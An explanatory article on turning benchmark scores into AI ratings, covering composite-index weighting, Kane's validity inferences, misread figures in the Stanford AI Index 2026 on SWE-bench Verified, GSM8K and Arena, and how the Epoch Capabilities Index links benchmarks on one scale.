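# Using benchmark compilations and public safety reports as evidence for rating AI systems

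## How test results become ratings

A rating of an AI system is a grade or score for a model, or for the company that makes it, based on stated criteria. (A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT.) Raters seldom run their own tests. They mostly combine scores that other people have published with the judgement of experts who know the research, and give the result as a letter, a number or a place in a ranking. Buyers, regulators and journalists then use these ratings. How far a rating should be trusted depends on the evidence behind it and on what information is lost at each step between that evidence and the rating.

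### From a test to a decision

A rating usually starts with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) list four parts of a benchmark: a problem to solve, a standard dataset with a portion held back for evaluation, a measure of success, and a public leaderboard. Their simplest example is MNIST, in which a program has to name the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image.

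The people who run a test may work for the model's developer, a university or an outside evaluator. They can look at every answer, but they mostly publish averages, and readers can't tell from an average which questions the model failed. Developers often put these averages in a system card, their own report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards.

A compilation, such as the Stanford AI Index, then brings together many benchmark results or statistics that others produced. In an evidence synthesis, such as the International AI Safety Report, experts review existing research and state what it supports. The case for relying on either is that no reader can check thousands of results, and a purchasing manager may have only an afternoon to try. In *The Price of Intelligence*, for example, Zhu (2026) needed 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks just to hold quality constant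 in an index of AI prices.

Compilations of benchmark scores tend to omit where each score came from, but Zhu recorded the sources. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had produced 23.3% of the scores itself, third-party leaderboards supplied 33.9%, developers reporting on their own models supplied 26.0%, and the remaining 16.8% had no attributed source. Zhu used ten of the benchmarks to link older models to newer ones, and the rest of the scale depended on those links. Developers' own figures made up 40% of the scores on these ten benchmarks, against 19% on the others.

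In the third step, someone turns the collection into a rating or a composite index, which is a single number computed by rescaling, weighting and combining several measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale, is an example. This step loses the model's profile of strengths and weaknesses. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes a platform for evaluating how AI affects people. The model GLM-5.2 ranked near the bottom there when the researchers pooled all the positive measures, but first on the positive measures of creativity support, so a novelist choosing by the pooled rank would have passed over it.

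The results may then lead to a purchase, a rule or a headline. Zhu (2026) notes in *One Capability or Many?* that leaderboard rankings inform what organisations buy and what regulators scrutinise. The person deciding often has little more than the rank. The margin of error is usually missing well before that point. Zhu reports that in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading conferences, only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

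### What can be wrong with a score

A human baseline is the score people achieved on a benchmark, used as a reference point for models. If practising lawyers average 70 on a set of legal questions, a model that scores 75 looks "better than a lawyer", but the comparison depends on which lawyers sat the test, how long they had and whether they could look anything up. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) decided against using human baselines in their analysis, saying that these are often unavailable or inconsistently measured.

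Akhtar and colleagues studied saturation, the point at which top models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. MNIST is a clear example, since current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the error expected from a test of that length, and found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often. Because they treated the best score so far as the ceiling, a benchmark can also count as saturated when the leading models all have similar but mediocre scores. They also discounted test length steeply, treating a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. When they used the full length instead, the order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changed, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation band. It seems safe to conclude that benchmarks tend to become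 saturated with age, but the exact share that are saturated is much less certain.

Contamination means that test material has got into a model's training data, which can inflate its score. If a developer trains a model on a website that includes an exam and its answers, the model may simply recite them. Contamination is hard to prove from outside, so Zhu's price study looked for a symptom of it, which was models from different years scoring differently on a benchmark despite having the same overall ability. Six of the nine benchmarks that allowed this test showed the symptom. Dropping those six barely changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998 between old and new, but it did change the distances between them. Under one statistical treatment, the estimated yearly fall in the price of AI, at constant quality, went from about 59% to about 32%. The treatment Zhu had picked in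 advance gave a smaller drop, from 40% to 29%, which could be chance. A suspect test can apparently leave the ranking right but make any estimate of the leader's margin unreliable.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to get a model's best performance. A model may get a long multiplication wrong if it has to answer at once, but get it right with a calculator. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, note that the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context all shift scores systematically. Asking more questions of the same kind will not average out these shifts as it would random errors. Two honest testers can therefore publish different scores for the same model, and whoever compiles the scores has to decide how to handle the difference. In Zhu's data, 357 model-benchmark pairs had more than one published score.

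The last term, construct validity, is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. A "reasoning" test made of famous puzzles may measure memory instead. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Mathematical ability is an example. Researchers can still gather evidence about it, because scores on several mathematics benchmarks should agree more with one another than with scores on tests of something else. According to Zhu, only 53.4% of benchmarks in the review of 445 articles came with any such evidence. *Measuring what Matters* warns that without it, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

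### Three choices in every composite index

Even with flawless scores, the maker of an index has to make three decisions. Two invented models show how much a ranking can depend on them. Model A scores 90 on one test and 50 on another; model B scores 70 and 68. With equal weights, A leads by 70 to 69. If the first test gets 40 per cent of the weight and the second gets 60 per cent, B leads by 68.8 to 66 on the same test scores. B leads whenever the first test's weight is below about 47 per cent, and most people could not justify choosing equal weights over a split that close to equal.

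The standard guide to these decisions is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre for people who rank countries. It describes weights as "essentially value judgements", however sophisticated the method behind them. Equal weighting is also a value judgement, because it treats every test as equally important. Including two tests that measure nearly the same thing counts it twice. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a real leaderboard of six benchmarks, two of which ranked models almost identically. The top model changed in 38% of 10,000 random sets of weights, and 23 different models ranked first at least once. A table of ten well-separated models would be more stable, since this leaderboard covers well over a thousand models, presumably with many near-ties at the top. The choice of benchmarks mattered more than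 their weights. When the researchers removed one of the two overlapping benchmarks, the leader fell to fourth, but nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten.

Rescaling comes before weighting because tests use different units and, in the handbook's phrase, one should not add up apples and oranges. A common method, min-max, sets the lowest score in the group to 0 and the highest to 1, so each model's result depends on which other models are in the group. If A and B are rescaled alone, they tie, because each gets a 1 on one test and a 0 on the other. If the group also includes a weak model that scores 60 and 10, A leads B by 0.84 to 0.67 on equal weights. If the weak model scores 30 and 20 instead, B leads A by 0.83 to 0.81.

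Fixed reference points avoid this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) converts each raw score s into (s − f) / (h − f), where f is a lower reference score and h an upper one, so a model that matches the upper reference gets 1. The report also raised the upper reference as stronger models appeared, and it notes that totals are directly comparable only when they use the same set of references. Comparing this year's index value with last year's therefore requires first checking whether the references changed.

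The third choice is how to combine the rescaled and weighted scores. In an ordinary average, a high score on one test can offset a low score on another. A geometric mean, which for two tests is the square root of the product of their scores, penalizes low scores more, and under it B beats A by 69.0 to 67.1 even with equal weights. The geometric mean may be better for a buyer who wants an all-rounder. The choice matters more when parts of a rating concern safety, since an average allows excellent paperwork to make up for a missing safeguard.

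*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives an example of a complete method. It applies min-max normalisation to each benchmark, sorts the benchmarks into a general and a specialised group, gives each group half the total weight, and weights benchmarks equally within a group. Each step is ordinary, but together they make a benchmark in the smaller group count for more than one in the larger, which a reader of the final ranking is unlikely to guess.

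### Kane's four inferences

Whether a score or a rating is good enough depends on what somebody wants to do with it. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, built a method on this idea. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, treats the interpretation of a test score as an argument, a chain of inferences from the score to a conclusion or an action, and holds that this argument is what has to be valid. The report works through the example of a college that uses an algebra test to decide which new students may take calculus and which need a remedial course first. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, gives the fullest statement of the method. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, divide the chain into four inferences, each of which can fail separately.

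*Scoring* is the inference that the score captures what the test-taker did. It can fail if the answer key is wrong or the marking rule is crude. On ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, a model gets five guesses per picture. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" earn full marks for a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", while five sensible guesses about a dog in a street can count as an error because none matches the one official label.

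*Generalisation* is the inference that the result holds beyond these particular questions. Kane notes that people say "John got a 60 on the placement test" and leave out the day, the room and the marker, because they assume that none of these made a difference. This assumption can be tested for AI models. Researchers rebuilt ImageNet with new pictures using the original method, and models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new set, although their ranking held. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the pictures. If so, the absolute scores were sensitive to such differences even without any cheating.

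*Extrapolation* is the inference from test results to performance outside tests. In Kane's example, a student who does well on a multiple-choice algebra test should also be able to use algebra in the middle of a calculus problem. The equivalent for a model would be inferring from its answers to law exam questions that it can do useful work in a law office. Good evidence for this inference is scarce, and weak evidence can be mistaken for it. Zhu's price study audited its own capability scale against all four inferences and gave it a pass on extrapolation, partly because the scale agreed with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is itself made from benchmark scores.

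*Decision* is the inference that the result supports its intended use. Even an accurate test may not support that inference. Cook and Hatala give the example of the prostate-specific antigen test, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it leads to needless biopsies and because treating the cancers it finds often does not help the patient. It remains useful for following a cancer that has already been diagnosed and treated. Similarly, it makes sense for Kane's college to send weak students to a remedial course only if the course works. Cook and Hatala require more evidence when the stakes are higher, so a ranking that is adequate for a shortlist of suppliers may be far from adequate for a legal restriction.

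Kane's four inferences are "intended as examples and not as a checklist", a phrase that Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024) quote in *The interpretation-use argument* to criticize colleagues who fill in all four by habit. Kane also compared the inferences to the spans of a bridge, which may have to close if even one span fails, and Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this comparison to benchmarks. Unlike a high score in an average, a strong inference does not make up for a failed one. For example, careful marking will not make up for a test that has nothing to do with the job.

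## Two misleading figures in the Stanford AI Index 2026

The AI Index is a yearly report of statistics about artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The 2026 edition, the ninth, came out in April and covers research, investment, jobs, medicine, education, law and public opinion in more than 400 pages. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), governments, research institutions and companies around the world rely on it. A small team at Stanford compiles and writes the report. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International lead its steering committee. Most of the other members are academics, but some work for companies whose models the report covers, including Google and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

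An error in a report like the AI Index can spread widely because journalists and raters copy from it, and other people copy from them. Two examples in the 2026 edition are a figure about coding and a figure about faulty test questions. Both started as reasonable measurements, but their meaning changed before they reached readers.

### Scores and human baselines

Both figures come from the chapter on technical performance, which Stanford HAI also publishes separately as the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The chapter compiles other people's scores and reports no tests of its own. Epoch AI supplied the scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vals.ai, a company that tests models, supplied those on MMMU, which has college-level questions with diagrams and tables. Ratings by ordinary users came from Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, and many of the other charts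 reproduce leaderboards that benchmark makers maintain.

The AI Index 2026 also includes scores from companies' papers, blog posts and product announcements, and states that it assumes these are accurate. The same chapter notes that some models have done worse in independent tests than their developers reported. The assumption is understandable, since no small team could rerun every test, but a developer's score published in the Index is still the developer's claim rather than an independent finding.

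To show very different tests on one chart, the team takes the best model's score on each benchmark in a given year and expresses it as a percentage of the human baseline:

relative performance = 100 × (best model's score ÷ human score)

On GPQA Diamond, the best model of 2025 scored 93.0% and expert human validators scored 81.2%. Dividing the first score by the second gives a relative performance of about 115%, although the scores are only about 12 percentage points apart.

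The meaning of the human score differs between tests. For MMMU it is the score of the best human expert, 88.6%, while for GPQA Diamond it is the score of a group of validators. A model at 100% of the human score has therefore matched the top performer on MMMU but presumably a fairly typical expert on GPQA Diamond. On LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, human experts working under a 15-minute limit scored 53.7%, and the best model scored 57.7%. Stanford HAI leaves this benchmark out of the chart, but dividing the model's score by the human score, as the chart does for other tests, would put the model at 107% of human performance. That figure would suggest superhuman reading, although the model got about two in five questions wrong.

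Dividing by the human score also gives each benchmark a different maximum. If people score 50% on a test, a model can reach 200% of the baseline, but if they score 95%, the maximum is about 105%. Two lines on the chart can therefore be far apart just because people scored differently on the two tests.

### "Close to 100%" on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem is based on a fault or missing feature that was reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and then resolved by a developer. The model receives the report and the code from before the developer's change, and has to write its own solution.

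Two sets of tests, which the model does not see, then run on the result. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the repair works. The second checks that the repair has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers reviewing each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

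Stanford HAI writes that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose "from approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025". About 25 pages later, a chart based on the benchmark's leaderboard shows the best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, at 76.8% in February 2026. Both can be true because the first statement comes from the discussion of human baselines and means close to 100% of the human score, while 76.8% is the share of problems the model solved.

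Neither the chart of rescaled scores nor the chapter's appendix gives the human score for SWE-bench Verified, so readers have to infer it from the best raw score at the time, which was 76.8% on the leaderboard or 80.9% according to OpenAI. If "close to 100%" means 95% or more, the human score must have been between 77% and 85%. On the same scale, the "60%" for 2024 would mean that the best model then solved 46% to 51% of the problems, so the year's gain was about 30 percentage points, not 40, though that is still very large. The best model still failed on about one in five problems, which a reader who takes "close to 100%" at face value would not realize.

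A human score of about 80% is also hard to interpret here. Problems enter the set only after a developer has solved them, so in one sense the human score is 100%. A lower score would have to come from a trial in which other engineers attempted the problems, presumably under a time limit and in unfamiliar code.

Even the raw scores vary with the source. Stanford HAI's timeline of model releases gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of at least 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which is probably Anthropic's own figure, while the leaderboard chart gives the same model 71.4%. Elicitation probably explains the difference, because a developer can choose the tools and instructions that suit its model best. The gap of nearly six points is almost as large as the gap between first and tenth place on that chart, so a rater who mixed the two kinds of score could put the ten models in almost any order.

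The press mostly left out the human baseline. In the list of takeaways at the front of the full report, Stanford HAI wrote that performance rose to "near 100% of meeting the human baseline". This clumsily worded qualification was probably there from the start, because Analytics Drift's *The Stanford AI Index 2026 Is Out. The Capability Numbers Are Historic* (2026), a post from the day of release, includes it. But VentureBeat (2026) reported that agents had gone from 60% to near 100% in a year, and added only that the benchmark evaluates the ability to resolve real software issues. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) also left out the baseline. The chapter's own sentence lacks the words "of the human baseline" too, which makes the mistake easy.

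VentureBeat and The Decoder also misread another sentence in the takeaways. In it, Stanford HAI mentioned the gold medal that Google's Gemini Deep Think won at the International Mathematical Olympiad alongside the finding that "the top model" reads analog clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. Both outlets assumed that the two results came from the same model. In the chapter's chart of clock-reading scores, the top model is OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High, and Gemini Deep Think does not appear. It is much safer to quote the Index from its charts than from its summary.

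### Faulty tests and memorised answers

In February 2026, two months before the Index came out, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82, the tests accepted only repairs written in a particular way. One test looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests covered things the description left out. For example, a developer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once, and the benchmark describes only one of them to the model but tests for all three.

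The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, which are bound to include a disproportionate share of the faulty ones. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the rest. If a model can't pass faulty problems legitimately, the highest legitimate score is about 84%, and the leading models were already close to that in early 2026.

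But some models passed such problems, and OpenAI suspected contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly specify, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on every problem in the set. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one description and its fix when given only the task's identification number.

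This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but it does not show how much this raised their scores. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked the questions and might have revealed some of them. OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases. It did not publish how many problems each model had memorised. OpenAI also had a commercial interest, because a competitor's model led the leaderboard that month. However, it was criticising a benchmark it had created itself, and it printed examples that anyone can check.

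Nobody has measured whether faulty tests lower scores more than contamination raises them. A lead of a point or two at the top of this leaderboard may therefore reflect memorization as much as skill. Stanford HAI does not mention the audit in its section on SWE-bench, though it had time to include a finding from February, since the same chapter includes Arena ratings from March 2026.

### The 42% error rate on GSM8K

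Stanford HAI misreports the findings of *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a review of nine widely used benchmarks. It writes that the review found rates of invalid questions "ranging from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K". (MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems.) The review did not find that 42% of GSM8K's questions are invalid.

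They wanted to spare experts from reading thousands of questions by flagging the ones most likely to be faulty. For each benchmark they built a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for every model and a column for every question. Anyone who ranks models by average score assumes that this one number sums up a model's ability. Truong and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the chance of a right answer follows the Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory (a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together on one scale):

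P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability on every question, so models that get one question right should be more likely to get any other right. A question that weak models get right and strong models get wrong breaks this pattern, often because the answer key is wrong.

The researchers measured how closely success on each question correlated with success on the others, and picked out the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. Experts then reviewed those questions. A psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment reviewed the ones from GSM8K, two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical ones, and a native speaker reviewed the Thai ones. In the worst benchmark, 84% of the 50 questions were flawed.

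Stanford HAI almost certainly printed counts as percentages in its version of the chart by Truong and colleagues. According to the original chart's caption, the number beside each bar is a count of flawed questions among the 50, with each question worth 2%. Stanford HAI's version gives the values as 2%, 2%, 6%, 6%, 9%, 23%, 26%, 31% and 42%. A percentage of 50 questions has to be an even number, so 9%, 23% and 31% are impossible. Read as a count, 42 out of 50 is 84%, which is the highest rate that Truong and colleagues report.

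The more serious mistake was to treat these numbers as error rates for whole benchmarks. In Kane's terms this is a failure of generalisation, because the experts' results apply only to questions that the researchers had picked because they looked flawed. Similarly, if a customs officer searches the 50 most suspicious suitcases on a flight and finds contraband in 42, it doesn't follow that 84% of all the suitcases on the flight contain contraband. The table assumes that the Index's numbers are counts and compares them with the size of each test.

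| Benchmark | Rate in the AI Index | Flawed among the 50 most suspicious | Questions in the set | Confirmed flaws as share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42% | 42 (84%) | 997 | 4.2% |
| MMLU, five subjects | 31% | 31 (62%) | 565 | 5.5% |
| ThaiExam | 26% | 26 (52%) | 560 | 4.6% |
| MedQA | 23% | 23 (46%) | 998 | 2.3% |
| AIR-Bench | 9% | 9 (18%) | 5,693 | 0.2% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 6% | 6 (12%) | 261 | 2.3% |
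| MMLU clinical knowledge | 6% | 6 (12%) | 252 | 2.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 2% | 2 (4%) | 500 | 0.4% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 2% | 2 (4%) | 271 | 0.7% |

The figures in the last column are minimums, because nobody in this study read most of the remaining questions. This limitation matters most for AIR-Bench, a safety test, where the experts read fewer than one question in a hundred. Even using these minimums, GSM8K is no longer the worst benchmark on the list.

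Truong and colleagues give several other figures for GSM8K, which differ mainly because people define "invalid" differently. They cite earlier work that put the rate at about 5%. For their own experiments, they used labels from the same earlier researchers that mark 88 of 997 questions (8.8%) as invalid, and they don't explain why this rate is higher. Their expert found 16 more invalid questions, bringing the total to 104, or a little over 10%.

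The researchers also asked an OpenAI model, o1, to review the first 100 questions, and people checked the result. About 30 were invalid, but in roughly 28 of those the fault was in the automatic grader used by HELM, the public leaderboard from which the researchers took their data. The grader rejected "15.0" when the key said "15", and it marked $7.00 wrong and $7 right. Only about two of the 100 questions had ambiguous wording or a wrong answer in the key. That is fewer than the earlier labels suggested, so the two groups of reviewers may have applied different standards. A tester with a better grader would avoid most of these faults without changing the questions.

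Even a 5% error rate can matter a great deal for a ranking. When the best models get nearly everything right, much of the remaining difference between their scores comes from how they happen to answer the faulty questions. Truong and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, ranked third from last on GSM8K before the earlier researchers corrected the test and second from the top afterwards. So the Index is right that invalid questions are a problem, and a rater who uses GSM8K should use the corrected version. But a rater who believed the 42% figure might discard the test or distrust benchmarks in general.

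Some readers drew that conclusion. CloudTweaks' *Stanford 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) said that nearly half of the questions in GSM8K were flawed, and called such a benchmark "noise with a leaderboard attached". VentureBeat repeated the claim that error rates reach 42% on widely used evaluations. Stanford HAI does not appear to have issued a correction, and a copy of the AI Index from June 2026 or later still has the figure.

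### What an Arena rating means

The Index's claims about which company or country is ahead rest largely on Arena, formerly LMArena. A visitor to the site types in a request, reads answers from two models without knowing which models they are, and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual chess scale, the gap d between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated side will win:

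P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model has a 50% chance of winning a vote against a model with the same rating, and about a 91% chance against one rated 400 points lower. If a model wins more votes than its rating predicts, the rating is too low and must rise until the predictions match the votes.

This formula uses only the gap between two ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change none of the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary and percentages of a rating have no meaning, just as a day at 20 °C isn't twice as warm as a day at 10 °C. Stanford HAI nevertheless reports that in March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6 with 1,503 points, led the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview with 1,464, by 2.7%. The same 39-point lead would be 8.4% if every Arena rating were 1,000 points lower, and 1.6% if every rating were 1,000 points higher. The chapter also gives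 the lead of the best closed model (one whose developer keeps the trained program private) over the best open one as 3.3% in one part and 3.4% in another. Stanford HAI seems to have divided the same 49 points by the higher rating in one case and the lower in the other, and neither choice is more correct.

By the formula, a lead of 39 points means that voters would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. The four leading companies, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, were within 22 points of one another, so the first would beat the fourth about 53% of the time. Arena's visitors saw a much wider gap between models in May 2023, when the best closed model led the best open one by 174 points, which corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons.

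If both models can handle most of what visitors ask, the votes will split nearly evenly even when one model is much better at harder work. Other charts in the same chapter give mixed evidence about the gap. On SWE-bench Verified, the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 was one point behind the leader. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, the top 15 entries were all American, with scores from 38.5% to 84.6%, although the leaderboard may have had few Chinese entrants. Stanford HAI's conclusion that the gap between the two countries "has effectively closed" is reasonable as a statement about chatbot preferences, but it needs more support as a statement about AI performance in general.

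Small leads also depend on how one reads the site's scores. Stanford HAI gives the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 1,503 in one chart and about 1,510 in another, and the error margins of many leading models overlap. Voters may also favour answers that are longer, more attractively styled or shown first, whether or not they are correct.

Whether companies can improve their ratings by selective submission is also disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), which Stanford HAI summarises, argues that developers who privately test several versions of a model gain an unfair advantage. If a company tests ten equally good versions in this way, and chance typically moves each rating by 8 points, the highest-rated version will on average score about 12 points above its true level. That is more than the 8-point gap between Anthropic and xAI at the top of the table. Singh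 and colleagues also found that some developers receive more of Arena's data than others, and that training on this kind of data improves a model's results on tests derived from Arena.

Arena rejected the charge of unfairness in 2025, replying that any developer could submit more models for testing. That is a fair answer to the complaint about equal access, but a company that tests ten versions still has more chances to be lucky than a company that tests one. Fresh votes on the released version would remove the luck, but a model that had really adapted to the tastes of Arena's visitors would keep its advantage. In 2025 critics accused Meta of tuning special versions of Llama 4 for leaderboards in this way, which the company disputed. A rater can reasonably use Arena as evidence of what people like in a chatbot, but should give little weight to gaps of 10 or 20 points.

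### Sources and stated limits

Stanford HAI deserves credit for publishing enough information that anyone with the report can make the checks in this section in an afternoon. Its charts include a source line, often with a link to the leaderboard, and the appendix lists the papers in full. The team also publishes the data behind its charts. It kept the label "Precision@50" on its chart of invalid questions, which is the technical name for the share of the first 50 flagged questions that prove to be flawed. That label strongly suggests that the numbers do not describe whole tests.

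The Stanford AI Index 2026 also devotes several pages to the weaknesses of benchmarks. It discusses contamination and saturation, with scores rising 30 points in a year even on a test as hard as Humanity's Last Exam, and warns that unusual prompting makes scores from different developers hard to compare. It notes how little developers publish about the social effects of their models. It supports tests of people and AI working together because most benchmarks leave out the human user.

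The Index mostly gives these warnings separately from the numbers they concern. The caution about Arena is in the middle of the technical chapter, while the 2.7% lead is in the second of the fifteen takeaways at the front, and The Decoder reported it from there without the caution. Raters will get more from the Index if they use it to find sources, following each chart's source line and taking the number from the source itself.

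## How the Epoch Capabilities Index puts many benchmarks on one scale

The Stanford AI Index puts different benchmarks on one chart by dividing each score by a human score. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI instead estimates how hard each test is from the results of models that took some of the same tests. It then gives each model a single score that accounts for this difficulty. In its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The previous record was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. How much a five-point difference means depends on how Epoch constructs the scale.

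### Linking tests that few models share

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single test can track progress for long. Newer, harder tests are little use for comparing older models, since most would score near zero. Testers also don't run every model on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the index with data on 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which included only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores.

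Models with no tests in common can still be compared if other models have scores that connect those tests. In Epoch's data for three mathematics benchmarks, Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 54% on GSM8K, the school word problems, and has no score on the other two. GPT-5, from 2025, has no GSM8K score, but it scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice paper for a selective school competition, and 25% on FrontierMath, which is therefore the harder of the two. GPT-4o mini is one of the models that connect GSM8K to the competition paper. It scored 91% on GSM8K but only 7% on the paper, so the paper is much harder. GPT-5 must therefore be far more capable than Mistral 7B, although they share none of these tests. The index at that time rated GPT-5 at 150 and Mistral 7B at 112.

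To turn such comparisons into distances, Epoch needs a formula that connects capability with scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its score on the index), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50% on the benchmark. Truong and colleagues used nearly the same formula to find suspicious questions, but they applied it to single questions rather than whole benchmarks and did not include a slope.

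Rearranging the formula gives the distance between a model and a benchmark, where p is the score:

C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / a

Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1. Model X takes only the easy test and scores 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Model Y scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one, so its capability is 20 points above the easy test's difficulty and 20 points below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 40 points harder. If model Z takes only the hard test and scores 50%, it must be 40 points more capable than X. With real data, nobody knows the slopes in advance, and different models that took both tests give somewhat different distances between them, so Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to find the best overall fit.

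Item response theory normally works with right and wrong answers to single questions. Ho and colleagues used average benchmark scores instead because testers often don't publish anything more detailed, and this let them include many more benchmarks. As they point out, it also means that randomly splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight. Epoch's choice of benchmarks therefore affects the weighting, even though Epoch sets no weights by hand.

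### What the slope does

Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| Model's index score | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

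A model's index has to rise by about 35 points for its WeirdML score to go from 20% to 80%, but only by about 13 points for the same change on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI separates models sharply if they are close to its difficulty, but is nearly useless for other models. A shallow one like WeirdML separates models less sharply but over a wider range, probably because it mixes easy and hard tasks.

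Neither benchmark helps much in comparing the two record holders. By the formula, a model at 174 should score 99.8% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML, while one at 169 should score 99.3% and 87%. A harder test, such as a hypothetical one with a difficulty of 170, would separate them better. If its slope is 0.21, the model at 174 has an expected score of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.84)), or about 70%, and the model at 169 about 45%. If the slope is 0.08, the expected scores are 58% and 48%. The same five-point gap on the index therefore corresponds to 25 percentage points on a test with the steeper slope, 10 on one with the shallower slope and half a point on ARC-AGI.

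On a given benchmark, five more points multiply the odds of success (the expected share of success divided by the expected share of failure) by the same factor wherever the model started. That factor is e^(5a), or about 2.9 on the steep benchmark and 1.5 on the shallow one. In this sense the scale is linear, and Epoch AI says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in index points. For example, a company might get nothing from a model's first thirty points of improvement and a great deal from the next five, if those make the model reliable enough to use unsupervised.

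Models' actual benchmark scores also differ from those their index scores would predict. In Epoch's mathematics data, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an index score of 146 and solved 10% of FrontierMath. GPT-5 mini, on its medium setting, scored four points lower on the index but solved 19%. Such exceptions are relevant to whether capability has one dimension, but a buyer with a specific job in mind can look at the benchmark closest to that job.

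### How Epoch fits the scale

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. As with Arena ratings, adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions, and neither would stretching the scale and reducing the slopes to match. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

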